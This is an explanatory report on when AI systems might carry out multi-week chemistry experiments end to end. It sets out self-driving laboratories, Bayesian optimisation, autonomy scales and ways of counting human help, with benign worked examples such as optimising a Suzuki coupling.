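# When AI systems will run multi-week chemistry experiments on their own, and what that would require

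## The forecasting question and the laboratory work it describes

Nathan Young asked users of the prediction market Manifold whether a neural net will be able to do "end to end significant chemistry experiments" before 2040. A neural net is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural nets. A prediction market lets people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share serves as the traders' joint estimate of the event's probability. Manifold uses play money, and any user can write a question.

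Young's question, *Can a neural net do end to end significant chemistry experiments before 2040?*, has two explicit conditions. The model has to control the machinery that does the physical work. In his example, he types "make sulphuric acid" and the machine makes it. The work also has to be much more complex than that, and long enough that an employer would assign several chemists to it for more than a week. Traders put the chance at 98% in December 2025, though commenters on the question disagreed somewhat about what would count.

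Work that keeps several chemists busy for more than a week mostly involves making and testing physical materials. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, the MIT chemical engineer Connor Coley (2026) calls this the "execution gap". He argues that AI has sped up the design of new molecules, but many still take months or years to make, and those with the best predicted scores often disappoint once chemists make them.

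### One project, step by step

A small, harmless example is a laboratory trying to raise the yield of a Suzuki coupling, a well-known reaction in which a palladium catalyst joins a molecular fragment carrying a boron group to one carrying bromine or another halogen. The published recipe works well on the published fragments but gives a yield of 20% on the laboratory's new starting materials. Yield is the amount of product a chemist gets divided by the most that the starting materials could have given, so if they could have made 200 milligrams, she has 40.

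The first part of her work takes skill but no manual labour. She reads about couplings of similar fragments and notes which base, solvent and temperature other chemists used, and which ligand (a molecule that binds to the palladium and changes how it behaves). She also needs a theory of why the yield is low. If most of the starting material is still there at the end, a more active catalyst or more heat may help. If the boron fragment fell apart before it could couple, more heat may well lower the yield further, and a milder base is more likely to help.

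Then she picks conditions. Eight ligands, four bases and three solvents give 96 combinations, or 384 if she also tests four temperatures. These combinations are the search space. Working by hand, she will use her experience to choose perhaps ten to try. Ordering anything missing from the shelf takes her minutes, but it takes days to arrive.

The chemist sets up the reactions by hand, weighing out solids by the milligram. Because oxygen can ruin the catalyst, she flushes each vial with nitrogen or works inside a sealed glovebox. The vials then stir on a hotplate for several hours or overnight, and she mostly waits. Now and then she draws a drop to check how much starting material remains. Each check is quick, but it takes practice to know whether to stop, carry on or give up on a vial.

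When the reaction finishes, the vial holds the wanted compound mixed with spent catalyst, leftover base, unreacted fragments and by-products. In the workup, the chemist shakes the mixture with water and an organic solvent, lets the two layers separate, keeps the layer containing the product and evaporates the solvent. To purify the residue, she runs it through a column of silica, where different compounds travel at different speeds, and collects the product as it comes out. Both steps take hours of work and can go wrong. The layers may form a froth that will not settle, or an impurity may leave the column together with the product.

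The next step is characterisation, in which she determines what she made, how much of it there is and how pure it is. A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum shows how the atoms connect, and a mass spectrometer measures the mass of the molecule. The instruments need little attention while they run, but interpreting their output again takes skill, especially when a spectrum contains an unexpected peak.

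Finally, she has to decide what to do with the results. Suppose one ligand raised the yield to 45% and the other nine vials showed no improvement. She could try close relatives of that ligand, but she might first repeat the successful reaction, since a single good result may come from a weighing error.

A round like this might take two days of labour time (the hours that skilled people put in) and a week of elapsed (calendar) time, with deliveries and overnight reactions making up most of the difference. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they help in applying Young's second demand, which concerns chemists' time. Two chemists have ten working days in a week, enough labour for five rounds. The coupling project would exceed his threshold only if it needed more than five rounds or covered several pairs of starting materials. A single reaction that only had to sit in an oven for a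 month would fall far short because it would need little labour.

### The machines

Equipment exists for most of these steps. A liquid handler is a bank of motorised pipettes that dispenses measured volumes into a plastic plate, commonly one with 96 small wells that can each hold a separate reaction. The 96 combinations above fit on one plate. High-throughput experimentation means running hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel like this. A robotic arm carries plates and vials from one instrument to the next.

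In a flow reactor, pumps push the ingredients through narrow tubing instead of mixing them in a flask. The ingredients react on the way, so the tube's length and the pumps' speed set the reaction time. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* that this gives continuous control over the conditions, lets instruments in the line monitor the reaction as it happens, and makes hazardous compounds safer to handle. They also describe automated purification systems that isolate small molecules with little human help.

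Chemists usually analyze a plate by liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, or LC-MS. The chromatograph pushes a tiny sample of the mixture through a packed tube, so that its compounds come out one after another, and the mass spectrometer measures the mass of each as it emerges. A peak at the right mass is good evidence of product, and the size of the peak gives a rough yield without any workup or purification. The identification can be wrong because two molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement have the same mass, and the yield is only rough because different compounds give signals of different strength for the same amount. A chemist therefore usually follows up a promising well by repeating the reaction on a larger scale, purifying the product and taking an NMR spectrum.

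How much labour this saves depends on the step. Molecule.one (2025) develops AI for chemistry and runs its own high-throughput laboratory. Aleksander Szkółka, a chemist there, estimates that his team routinely sets up more reactions in a day than he had set up in a five-year period. Analysing the reactions then became the difficulty, because existing software could not accurately process LC-MS data from so many different new products at such a small scale. The company had to train its own models to interpret the peaks. This is a company's account of its own laboratory, but it suggests that the number of reactions set up is a poor measure of how many usable results a laboratory produces.

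The chemist in the example, with her vials and hotplate, is not typical of the whole profession. A computational chemist who commented under Young's question pointed out that much of what drug and biotechnology companies pay chemists to do is already running automated tools on well-understood patterns, along with some data analysis.

### Who chooses the next experiment

A person using a liquid handler and an LC-MS still decides what goes into the wells. A closed loop is a cycle of choosing an experiment, running it, measuring the outcome and choosing again, without a person making the choices. *ChemOS* (2020), a paper on software for running closed loops, contrasts them with combinatorial chemistry, where researchers design the whole campaign before the first experiment starts.

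In the coupling project, let x be one combination of ligand, base, solvent and temperature, and f(x) its yield, which is unknown until the combination is tested. The equipment runs a first batch of, say, 48 of the 384 combinations. The software fits a model to those results, predicts f for the remaining 336 and uses the predictions to pick the next batch. It refits the model after each batch. The chemist specifies beforehand what to maximise and which ingredients the software may use, and she doesn't need to be present while the experiments run.

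A self-driving laboratory is automated equipment joined to an algorithm that uses each result to choose the next experiment. Abolhasani and Kumacheva (2023) give a similar definition in *The rise of self-driving labs in chemical and materials sciences*. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (2025) lists other names, including "robot scientist" and "materials acceleration platform". The same review sets out a scale of automation. At the top level, a laboratory would run this closed loop and also resolve its own safety hazards and clean, calibrate and maintain itself.

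Existing systems are narrower. Coley describes the best of them as "fenced-in explorers", quick and reliable inside a well-defined search space but limited to hypotheses that their equipment can test. In the coupling project, for example, if the boron fragment decayed in its bottle before anyone used it, all 384 combinations would perform poorly. The algorithm could not propose fresh material or a more stable boron group, because neither is on its list.

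A language-model agent could propose either. A large language model is a neural net trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools. The model writes a search query, some code or an instrument command, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. It can work with molecules because chemists can write their structures as strings of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES notation. Such an agent could search for reports of similar boron fragments, find that they degrade in storage, and order a more stable version. The main thing a language model adds to a self-driving laboratory is open-ended planning, which means deciding what to investigate and by which methods when no one has listed the options beforehand.

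The same freedom makes a new kind of error possible. Oh and colleagues warn that language models can produce plausible but false statements and that their output is partly random, so someone has to validate it. In chemistry, validation may require an experiment. If the agent is wrong about the boron fragment, the laboratory finds out after the delivery has arrived and the next plate has run.

A sound plan also omits many details. In 2019 MIT News described a system Coley helped build, in which software suggested a route to a molecule, expert chemists reviewed the route and refined it into a recipe, and a robotic platform assembled its own hardware and ran the reactions. Coley now says the robotic work from those years succeeded "only within narrow boundaries". AI-generated recipes lack detail, which reminds him of a familiar exercise in which children have to spell out for a robot how to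 make a sandwich. "Add the base and stir overnight" is enough for a trained chemist, but a machine also needs instructions for how fast to add the base and what to do if the mixture sets solid.

### From laboratory robots to language-model agents

Most of these ingredients are older than the current interest in AI. According to Oh and colleagues, drug researchers in the 1980s combined robots with analytical instruments to screen compounds in bulk, and by the early 2000s some systems joined synthesis, purification and characterisation end to end. Robots began to plan the experiments as well with Adam, the "robot scientist". The history in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) dates Adam's closed-loop design to 2004 and its discoveries to 2009. Adam worked on baker's yeast. Its software searched a model of yeast metabolism for enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, proposed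 candidate genes, and designed experiments to see how yeast grew without them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, that a typical one ran for four days, and that the system was designed to need people only to supply yeast strains and consumables. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12, three of which the team then verified by hand. It also got one wrong, because the gene has a regulatory role that could explain the same growth pattern and Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation. Self-driving laboratories guided by machine learning followed from the late 2010s. Language-model agents had reached chemistry by 2023, when Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues published *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* in *Nature*.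 By late 2026 projects were running for weeks. A post of 30 November, listed in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, announces a 31-day collaboration between Google's Gemini 4 and the company's own AI system, Maria, which the company calls "near-autonomous".

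## What "end to end", "multi-week" and "significant" have to mean

Whether a 31-day project that a company calls "near-autonomous" would satisfy Young depends largely on what people did during it. He set no limit on human help and never defined "significant", so two people could agree about everything that happened in a project and still disagree about whether it met his terms.

Five conditions make the milestone definite enough to check:

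1. The model controls the equipment that does the physical work.
2. It covers every stage, from a request in plain language to an interpreted result.
3. The work equals a stated amount of labour time.
4. The result matters to chemists.
5. Human help stays within a stated limit.

Young explicitly demands control and gives a rough amount of work. "End to end" implies that the model covers every stage, though one commenter under *Can a neural net do end to end significant chemistry experiments* asked whether that includes coming up with the hypothesis. In Young's sulphuric acid example, the person types a goal and the model has to supply everything after that, which suggests that it must also come up with any hypotheses it needs along the way.

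The most serious omission is a limit on human help. Suppose a model proposes twenty experiments, a chemist crosses out the twelve she thinks will fail, and the machines run the other eight with good results. The model planned every experiment that ran, but nobody can tell how the project would have gone without her. Here, an intervention means any human act during a run that changes a decision, corrects a plan or repairs a fault, so her twelve deletions are interventions. Restocking, such as refilling a solvent bottle, should be counted separately because it takes no judgement about the chemistry.

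Counting assisted and unassisted running time separately can give very different figures. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) describes a droplet reactor that could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, provided someone prepared fresh batches of one ingredient that went bad within two days. The paper lists an unassisted lifetime of two days and an assisted lifetime of up to a month, and a headline could accurately use either.

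*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) deals with people who fix laboratory faults through remotely operated robots. Someone who frees a jammed gripper this way has still intervened, even if nobody entered the lab.

An experiment should count as "significant" if someone who wanted the chemistry, and had no interest in AI, would have paid for the result. A careful negative result can qualify, because companies do pay to learn that a route won't work. A flask of sulphuric acid would not, even if the machine made it in a clever way. This test is more workable than requiring a discovery, which would rule out most of the chemistry that employers pay for. Another commenter remarked that lots of chemists aren't capable of significant experiments, which is a fair warning against setting the bar that high.

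This test must be separate from the one for human help. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that a system working on a question people have set may make an important discovery, while a fully independent one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

### Labour time and elapsed time

Young wrote "multiple chemists" and "more than a week", which means at least two chemists each working a 40-hour week, or 80 hours in total. With three chemists, the minimum would be 120 hours.

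"Multi-week" has to refer to this labour rather than to calendar time, because machines can work through the night. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, cite a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days while looking for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. If each experiment needed half an hour of a chemist's attention, the set would take 344 hours, or more than eight working weeks. On that assumption, the eight-day run contained over four times the labour that Young's minimum requires.

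The assumption matters a lot, though. If we counted each reaction in a high-throughput laboratory like Molecule.one's as the hours it would take by hand, the laboratory would pass 80 hours in a single morning. It makes more sense to count the hours chemists would need with the tools a well-equipped laboratory already has.

The comparison should also use the hours chemists would need to reach the same result, even if they took different steps. An algorithm may run 688 experiments where an experienced chemist would have picked fifty. At half an hour each, those fifty would take her 25 hours, well short of the 80-hour threshold. Nobody can observe the hours chemists would have needed, so someone has to estimate them, preferably chemists who write down their figure before they see the machine's results. Such estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, so an estimate of just 80 hours would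 be weak evidence that a project met the threshold. An estimate of 400 hours would be much more convincing, because the project would meet the threshold even if the true figure were half that.

### The argument that it has already happened

In the comments under *Can a neural net do end to end significant chemistry experiments*, a trader called CodeandSolder argued that the question should already resolve yes, because software can work out a plausible way to make a compound and machinery that carries out such procedures exists, probably off the shelf. On this view, a neural net only has to pass its procedure to the machinery. CodeandSolder linked to papers on both parts.

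Young asked whether anyone was doing this in a real laboratory. The trader conceded that joining the two sounded "a bit blow-up-the-lab-y" but was certain it was possible. Later in the thread Young explained that he was asking whether chemistry machines would be able to do chemistry "such as you'd pay a chemist to do", not "do chemistry machines exist". CodeandSolder answered that the linked papers already showed they could.

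CodeandSolder's argument shifts between claiming that someone could build the combination and claiming that someone has built it. The first claim holds up well. Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues published in 2023, connected a language model to web search, code and laboratory equipment, and it both designed and performed chemistry tasks. Tobias and Wahab describe RoboRXN, an IBM platform that used software to plan routes to candidate compounds and then made the chosen one. CodeandSolder would be right if planning and controlling the equipment were enough.

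But we can't infer from the existence of the parts how much work the combination can do or how much help it needs. King thinks machines can already do the individual components of science and that the central problem is integrating them. In his account, every link between components can fail. Software may translate a sound experimental design into the wrong instrument commands, or a robot may issue the right command and then drop the vial. *AgentChemist* (2026), which presents a robotic platform designed to handle such surprises, argues that existing systems "automate procedures, but not experiments".

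*Labference* (2026) tests one of these joins in a small simulation. A robot arm has to bring a scale with a sample already on it to a target reading by adding one of four weights. If the scale shows 170 grams and the target is 180, the arm should add the 10-gram weight. A system driven by a GPT language model chose correctly in all ten trials but completed only eight, because the weight sometimes slipped or fell from its grip. Two other models, trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, chose the right weight in only 20% and 18% of 50 episodes each. In some of their failures, they successfully moved the wrong weight onto the scale.

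Ten trials of one easy task in simulation can't give a failure rate for real laboratories, but we can calculate how failures compound over many steps. If failures are independent and the system can't recover from them, a ten-step procedure with an 80% success rate per step succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and a 300-step procedure with a 99% success rate per step succeeds about 5% of the time. A long procedure can therefore be very likely to fail even when each step almost always works, unless the system or a person notices failures and repairs them.

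Young's standard, "what you'd pay a chemist to do", is also too weak to use alone, because a week of data analysis would meet it. The computational chemist in the thread saw much paid chemistry as running automated tools, and thought neural nets weren't really needed for it. He thought people still do the physical work mostly because they are cheap to hire and can take up a new technique without a large capital investment. To exclude data analysis, the other conditions have to require a physical experiment.

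### Three readings of the milestone

The question can describe very different achievements, depending on how much human help is allowed and how wide a range of chemistry is required. The lenient, middle and strict readings below are this report's own. All three require at least 80 hours of labour and a result that someone would have paid for.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people may do | Choose among the AI's proposals, correct its plans, repair faults | Restock and carry out routine maintenance | Restock and carry out routine maintenance |
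| Where the work happens | On automated equipment, with people carrying samples between machines if necessary | In a laboratory built for one family of chemistry | In an ordinary laboratory designed for people |
| What the AI has to manage | One long campaign | A whole project within that family | Any project a chemist could be paid to do |

In the coupling project, under the lenient reading, a chemist could strike out a base she knows will destroy the boron fragment, and rerun a plate after a pipette tip clogged. Under the middle reading, the system has to catch both problems itself. Engineers may still have spent years fitting out the laboratory for couplings, as long as they don't rebuild or reprogram it for each request. Under the strict reading, the next request might be to grow crystals of an unrelated compound with whatever is on the shelves.

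No one can test a system on every project a chemist might do, so evidence for the strict reading would have to come from a sample of projects. Outsiders would choose them after the developers had finished the system, so that the developers couldn't prepare for them.

Young's text fits the middle reading best. One commenter, who was betting on no, proposed much the same thing, with the model connected to suitable equipment and the chemists only having to prompt it and collect the result. Young at one point suggested the wording "any end to end significant experiment that a human can currently do". "Any" can mean "at least one" or "every one". CodeandSolder took it to mean every one and objected that this would be a different question, about whether good humanoid robots would arrive by 2040 or somebody would automate every feasible procedure. Young wasn't sure that the change was significant,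 but it would replace the middle reading with the strict one, which could easily move the forecast date by many years.

The lenient reading fits Young's replies less well, since an employer would still be paying a chemist to supervise. But his published text doesn't rule it out, so someone resolving the question from that text alone might accept it.

### How the published scales compare

Researchers have written many scales of laboratory autonomy, mostly by borrowing the levels that the engineering body SAE International drew up for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* explicitly compares the investigator to the driver and the laboratory's equipment to the vehicle.

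Tobias and Wahab use five levels of laboratory autonomy. At Level 3, a laboratory runs its own closed loop and needs people only when something unusual happens. At Level 4, a scientist supplies the initial hypotheses, goals and plans, and the laboratory revises the hypotheses as results come in. At Level 5, people set a high-level goal, keep the machines stocked and maintained, and receive the results. Tobias and Wahab knew of no Level 5 laboratory in July 2025. The middle reading sets the same limit on human help as Level 5 but only for a single family of chemistry, so a laboratory could meet it without being the all-round artificial scientist that Level 5 describes.

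None of these levels depends on how much work the laboratory does. Tobias and Wahab give Level 3 to a system from 1988, in which a robotic arm and a light-absorption detector improved yields by adjusting the amount of one ingredient or the reaction time. A system could work at Level 3 for just an afternoon and do far less than 80 hours of labour.

The scales also rate the same machines differently. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a scale meant for large shared research facilities, puts it at Level 5. The mobile robot with its 688 experiments gets Level 3 from Tobias and Wahab and the equivalent of Level 4 in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*. Much of the disagreement is over labels.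 *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats "Level 5" and "self-driving laboratory" as synonyms, while Tobias and Wahab count a laboratory as self-driving from Level 3. A forecasting question that asked only for "Level 5 autonomy" would therefore be ambiguous.

King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, is the most useful for comparison because it specifies the human role at each level. The lenient reading resembles his Level 2, where people control the research programme and intervene repeatedly. The middle reading falls between Level 3, a closed loop inside a predefined question, and Level 4, where the system poses its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain. The strict reading amounts to Level 4 across all of chemistry. It doesn't require Level 5, where the system decides which problems are important, because most paid chemists work on problems that somebody else chose.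 Volk and Abolhasani likewise reserve their highest category, "self-motivated", for systems that set their own objectives, and in 2024 they knew of none.

A single number can also hide differences in how well a laboratory handles each task. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* reports on a framework for synthetic biology in which a laboratory may rank high for data analysis and low for generating hypotheses. The list of self-driving laboratories in Tobias and Wahab includes a 2022 system for Suzuki couplings whose users dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products by hand. Even if its software chose well, that system would not meet the requirement that the model cover every stage, and neither would a language model that only writes plans. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) holds that a system has to demonstrate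 autonomy through authority to act, feedback, recovery and constraints.

The middle reading requires more ability to recover from faults than most self-driving laboratories have. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes laboratories that choose their next experiment from "dark laboratories", which are meant to keep running and handle their own faults, and it describes robust recovery as still immature.

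*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) scores robots on adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity. A robot could score well on all of these while a chemist made every scientific decision, so a high score can't show that a project met the limit on human help. It is better evidence that a system meets the strict reading, where the robot has to cope with glassware and procedures that nobody arranged for it. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia find that most of the integrated laboratory systems they examined still follow scripts in fixed layouts, with little perception or error handling. *TARMAC* (2025) adds that general-purpose robots need fresh development work for each new experimental protocol because there is no standard way to specify reusable skills. If engineers spend three weeks programming a robot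 for one project, those weeks have to count as human help, even though they came before the run.

### Some hard cases

A single reaction left stirring for three weeks takes 504 hours of elapsed time. A chemist might spend four hours setting it up and working it up, plus 15 minutes a day checking on it, for a little over nine hours of labour. This reaction fails every reading. Nine such reactions run side by side, each needing separate attention, would take about 83 hours of labour over the same three weeks and pass the labour condition.

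A peptide synthesiser builds short protein chains by attaching amino acids one at a time and washing away the excess after each step. Suppose one follows a fixed script for two weeks. The additions and washes could take more than 80 hours by hand, but a laboratory that owns the machine would only pay someone to load it. No model makes any decisions either. *Position* (2025), a paper on combining AI models with laboratory robots, places equipment that runs predefined scripts at Level 0. Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* that people often confuse automation with autonomy, and calling this run autonomous would be a clear example. The work could meet the middle reading if a model took a request, chose which peptides to make, wrote the scripts, had the equipment purify and test the products, and used the results to choose the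 next set. The synthesiser itself would still make the same movements.

Cloud laboratories are harder to classify. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* defines them as automated facilities whose users submit experiments as code over the internet and receive the data without being there. Suppose that a model submits the code, but human operators carry the plates and load the instruments, following instructions on a screen. Young wanted machinery to do the physical experiment, and here people do some of the physical work. The experiment can still qualify under the lenient reading if the operators only move samples between machines, but not under the middle reading, which limits people to restocking and maintenance.

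The larger difficulty is that a good operator uses her own judgement without anyone noticing. If she is told to dissolve a solid and it won't dissolve, she warms the flask because she has seen this before. She has corrected the plan, but the log may show only that the step succeeded. To count a cloud-laboratory project as end to end, we need a record of what the operators did beyond their instructions.

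In the last case, a model reads the literature, designs a project, pays a contract laboratory to carry it out and interprets the laboratory's report. This fails all three readings because the laboratory's chemists do the experiment, although it looks end to end from the client's side and would show skill in planning and interpretation.

The model may still buy materials and equipment. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* treats outside reagents and instruments as compatible with autonomy, and human chemists order starting materials all the time. A custom ingredient that takes the supplier's chemists 30 hours to make is a less clear case. The simplest fix is to subtract those hours from the project's total. A project requiring 100 hours of labour would then count as 70 and fall below the threshold, while one requiring 200 would count as 170 and still pass.

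## Closed-loop optimisation within limits set by people

Tobias and Wahab say that optimisation, like the search for a higher yield in the coupling project, is the most common type of experiment in self-driving laboratories. King traces the approach to Eve, the robot his group built after Adam. Adam tested hypotheses, while Eve worked on early-stage drug discovery and focused more on searching a large set of compounds efficiently.

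Several methods can run such a search, including evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted, according to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), because it can find good conditions in a very large search space with relatively few experiments.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks an experiment

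The method combines a statistical model with a scoring rule. For every untried condition x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how far off the prediction is likely to be. The scoring rule, or acquisition function, turns these two numbers into one. A common version is the mean plus twice the standard deviation:

score(x) = μ(x) + 2σ(x)

The laboratory runs the condition with the highest score, adds the result to its data, refits the model and scores everything again.

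Suppose the model in the coupling project predicts a yield of 60 ± 2 for condition A and 50 ± 10 for condition B. A scores 60 + 2 × 2 = 64 and B scores 50 + 2 × 10 = 70, so the laboratory tries B, even though A has the higher predicted yield. B will probably do worse than A, but if the errors follow a bell curve, it has about a 5% chance of yielding more than 66, compared with about 0.1% for A. People choose the factor of 2. With a factor of 1, A would score 62 and B 60, and the laboratory would try A.

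A third condition, C, has the same ingredients as B but a slightly different temperature. The model predicts a yield of 45 ± 10 for C, which gives it a score of 65. Because B and C are so alike, the model treats their yields as correlated, say with a coefficient of 0.8. If B then yields 65, which is 15 more than predicted, the prediction for C rises by 0.8 × 15 = 12, to 57. Its standard deviation shrinks from 10 to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6. C now scores 69 and comes next, ahead of A, which has nothing in common with B and so stays at 64. If B had yielded 35 instead, C's score would have fallen to 45 and A would have come next. These figures assume that B's yield is measured without error. A Gaussian process, a common choice of model, makes this calculation for all the untried conditions at once, so one poor result can rule out many similar conditions.

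Equipment that runs reactions in parallel needs several experiments chosen before any results come in. Taking the two highest scores would give B and C, which are nearly the same experiment. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes a way to avoid this. The software picks B, updates the model as if B had yielded exactly the predicted 50, and then picks again. The prediction for C stays at 45 but its standard deviation drops to 6, so its score falls to 57, below A's, and the software picks A second.

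The correlations depend on how similar the model takes two options to be. Temperatures are easy to compare, since 80 degrees is closer to 85 than to 120. Ligands have no such order, and if the software numbers them from 1 to 8, the model will treat ligand 3 as more similar to ligand 4 than to ligand 8 for no chemical reason. *Leveraging an intelligent slug flow platform for self-optimization of reaction systems* (Wagner, Neun and colleagues, 2025) compared arbitrary labels of this sort with a description based on nucleophilicity, which is roughly how readily a molecule donates electrons to form a new bond. With the chemical description, the flow reactor optimised faster and found the right option as well as good conditions. But chemists had to know that nucleophilicity was the property to use.

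### Four searches

The mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days used Bayesian optimisation to search over ten variables. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, put an industrial robot arm on a wheeled base so that it could carry vials between eight stations around a laboratory. People could enter to reload consumables while it worked. The robot mixed a polymer catalyst with ingredients such as the amino acid cysteine, sodium hydroxide and several dyes, exposed the vials to light and took them to a gas chromatograph for analysis. The search dropped ingredients that reduced activity, and the best mixtures it found were six times as active as the initial ones.

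Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University (NC State) presented two laboratories in 2026. One, Flex-Cat, works on hydroformylation, an industrial reaction that turns simple feedstocks such as propylene into aldehydes for plastics and surfactants. The aldehyde comes in a linear and a branched form, and the balance between them depends on the reaction conditions and the ligand attached to the rhodium catalyst. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* reports 680 experiments with 16 ligands in three campaigns: one for the branched product, one for the linear product, and one for ligands that could switch between the two when the conditions changed. Flex-Cat found combinations that made the catalyst more than 2.5 times as active, as well as ligands that switch. The researchers then checked the top candidates in a reactor with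 ten times the volume.

The group's other laboratory, PoLARIS, makes nanoplatelets, which are light-emitting crystals billionths of a metre thick. Each recipe runs in a small droplet moving through a tube, and the equipment automatically measures the light from the product. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that PoLARIS completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. The university calls the material best in class but gives no figure for the gain in brightness.

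SAMPLE, a system built by Rapp and colleagues, searches for enzymes that tolerate more heat. Its task is in biology rather than chemistry, but it shows especially clearly what a months-long search involves. The team set the goal and supplied 34 DNA fragments, which the equipment could join to make 1,352 different enzymes. Many of these enzymes don't work at all, and testing them gives no information about heat tolerance. SAMPLE's software therefore estimates the probability that each enzyme will work and multiplies its heat-tolerance score by that probability. An enzyme with a score of 70 and a 40% chance of working gets 28, so it ranks below one with a score of 50 and a 90% chance, which gets 45. In simulations on older enzyme data, this rule needed only a third to a quarter as many measurements as the standard one.

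Four copies of the software started from the same six natural enzymes, and each tested three sequences per round for 20 rounds. All four found enzymes at least 12 °C more stable than the starting set after trying less than 2% of the possible sequences. When people remade the best enzymes by ordinary methods, the gains were smaller, nearly 10 °C for the top two. Small measurement errors on the six starting enzymes led the copies to search in different directions, so one found stable enzymes by round 7 and another took until round 17.

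The campaign lasted just under six months, but most of that was waiting. At 10 hours per round, 20 rounds add up to 200 hours of running time. A shipping delay took two and a half months, and downtime, robot malfunctions and restocking took much of the rest.

| | Goal | What the software could vary | Measurement | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robotic chemist | More hydrogen from water | Ten variables describing the mixture | Gas chromatography | 688 experiments in eight days |
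| Flex-Cat | Branched, linear or switchable product | 16 ligands and the reaction conditions | Automated analysis of the products | 680 experiments in three campaigns |
| PoLARIS | Brightest lead-free nanoplatelets | Amounts of chosen ingredients, temperature, reaction time | Light given off by each droplet's product | 120 experiments in 12 hours |
| SAMPLE | Enzymes that tolerate heat | 1,352 combinations of 34 fragments | Enzyme activity after heating | 20 rounds for each copy |

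People chose the goal, the variables and the measurement in all four cases. It is less clear who or what ended the searches. SAMPLE's four copies all ran for 20 rounds, including the one that had succeeded by round 7, so a fixed limit on rounds seems to have ended them. NC State gives no stopping rule for Flex-Cat or PoLARIS, and the abstract of Burger and colleagues states only that the search lasted eight days.

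### Choosing from a search space and defining one

In the notation of the coupling project, the software picks x from a set X to raise f(x). People had already written down X, built the instrument that measures f, and decided that f was worth raising. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as typical of self-driving laboratories, where the objectives, workflow, instruments and basic way of interpreting the measurements are in place before a campaign begins. Open-ended planning includes making those earlier decisions and changing them when the results warrant it.

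SAMPLE's software could only recombine the 34 fragments it had, some taken from natural enzymes and the others designed by people on a computer. The four copies tested seven enzymes containing designed fragments, and only two worked at all. The best enzymes consisted entirely of natural fragments. The software learned to avoid the designed ones, which was the correct response within its search space. Rapp and colleagues suspected that the designs had changed too much of the sequence at once, and proposed new ones with only two to five mutations per fragment. The software could not have proposed these, because they required fragments it didn't have.

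Making X enormous would make it more likely to contain something good. Rapp and colleagues calculate that a pool of 1,000 short pieces of DNA, split into 250 options for each of four positions, would give 250⁴, or nearly four billion, enzymes. But people would still have to pick the 1,000 pieces. A large X can also contain things that the laboratory can't make. *Sequential closed-loop Bayesian optimization as a guide for organic molecular metallophotocatalyst formulation* describes a search over 560 candidate molecules, all of which were supposed to come from one general reaction. The reaction didn't work for every combination of building blocks, so chemists had to help decide which molecules to pursue in each batch. After tests of 55 of the molecules, and then a second search that covered 107 of 4,500 possible reaction conditions, yields reached 88%. But by the definition used here, each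 of the chemists' decisions was an intervention.

A fixed measurement also limits a search. SAMPLE's equipment reads colour or fluorescence, so it can only improve properties that someone has found a way to measure through one of these. Rapp and colleagues consider this the greatest barrier to using it for new protein functions. Vasisht, Wiedner and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Flow Electrochemistry for Accelerated Catalyst Discovery*, tested a closed loop on three reactions and found that it needed better product detection to make well-informed decisions when little of the starting material had reacted. A chemist might concentrate the sample or use a more sensitive instrument, but an optimiser that can vary only the reaction conditions has to continue with the poor data.

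The goal is the hardest of the three to revise from inside the loop. Flex-Cat's most interesting result was the ligands that switch between products, which it found in a campaign that people had designed to look for them. An algorithm told only to maximise the linear product would have given a low score to any condition that produced the branched one, and its scoring rule would not have flagged the discovery even if the data had contained it. NC State also credits the researchers with working out, from the finished dataset, how a ligand's structure affects its selectivity.

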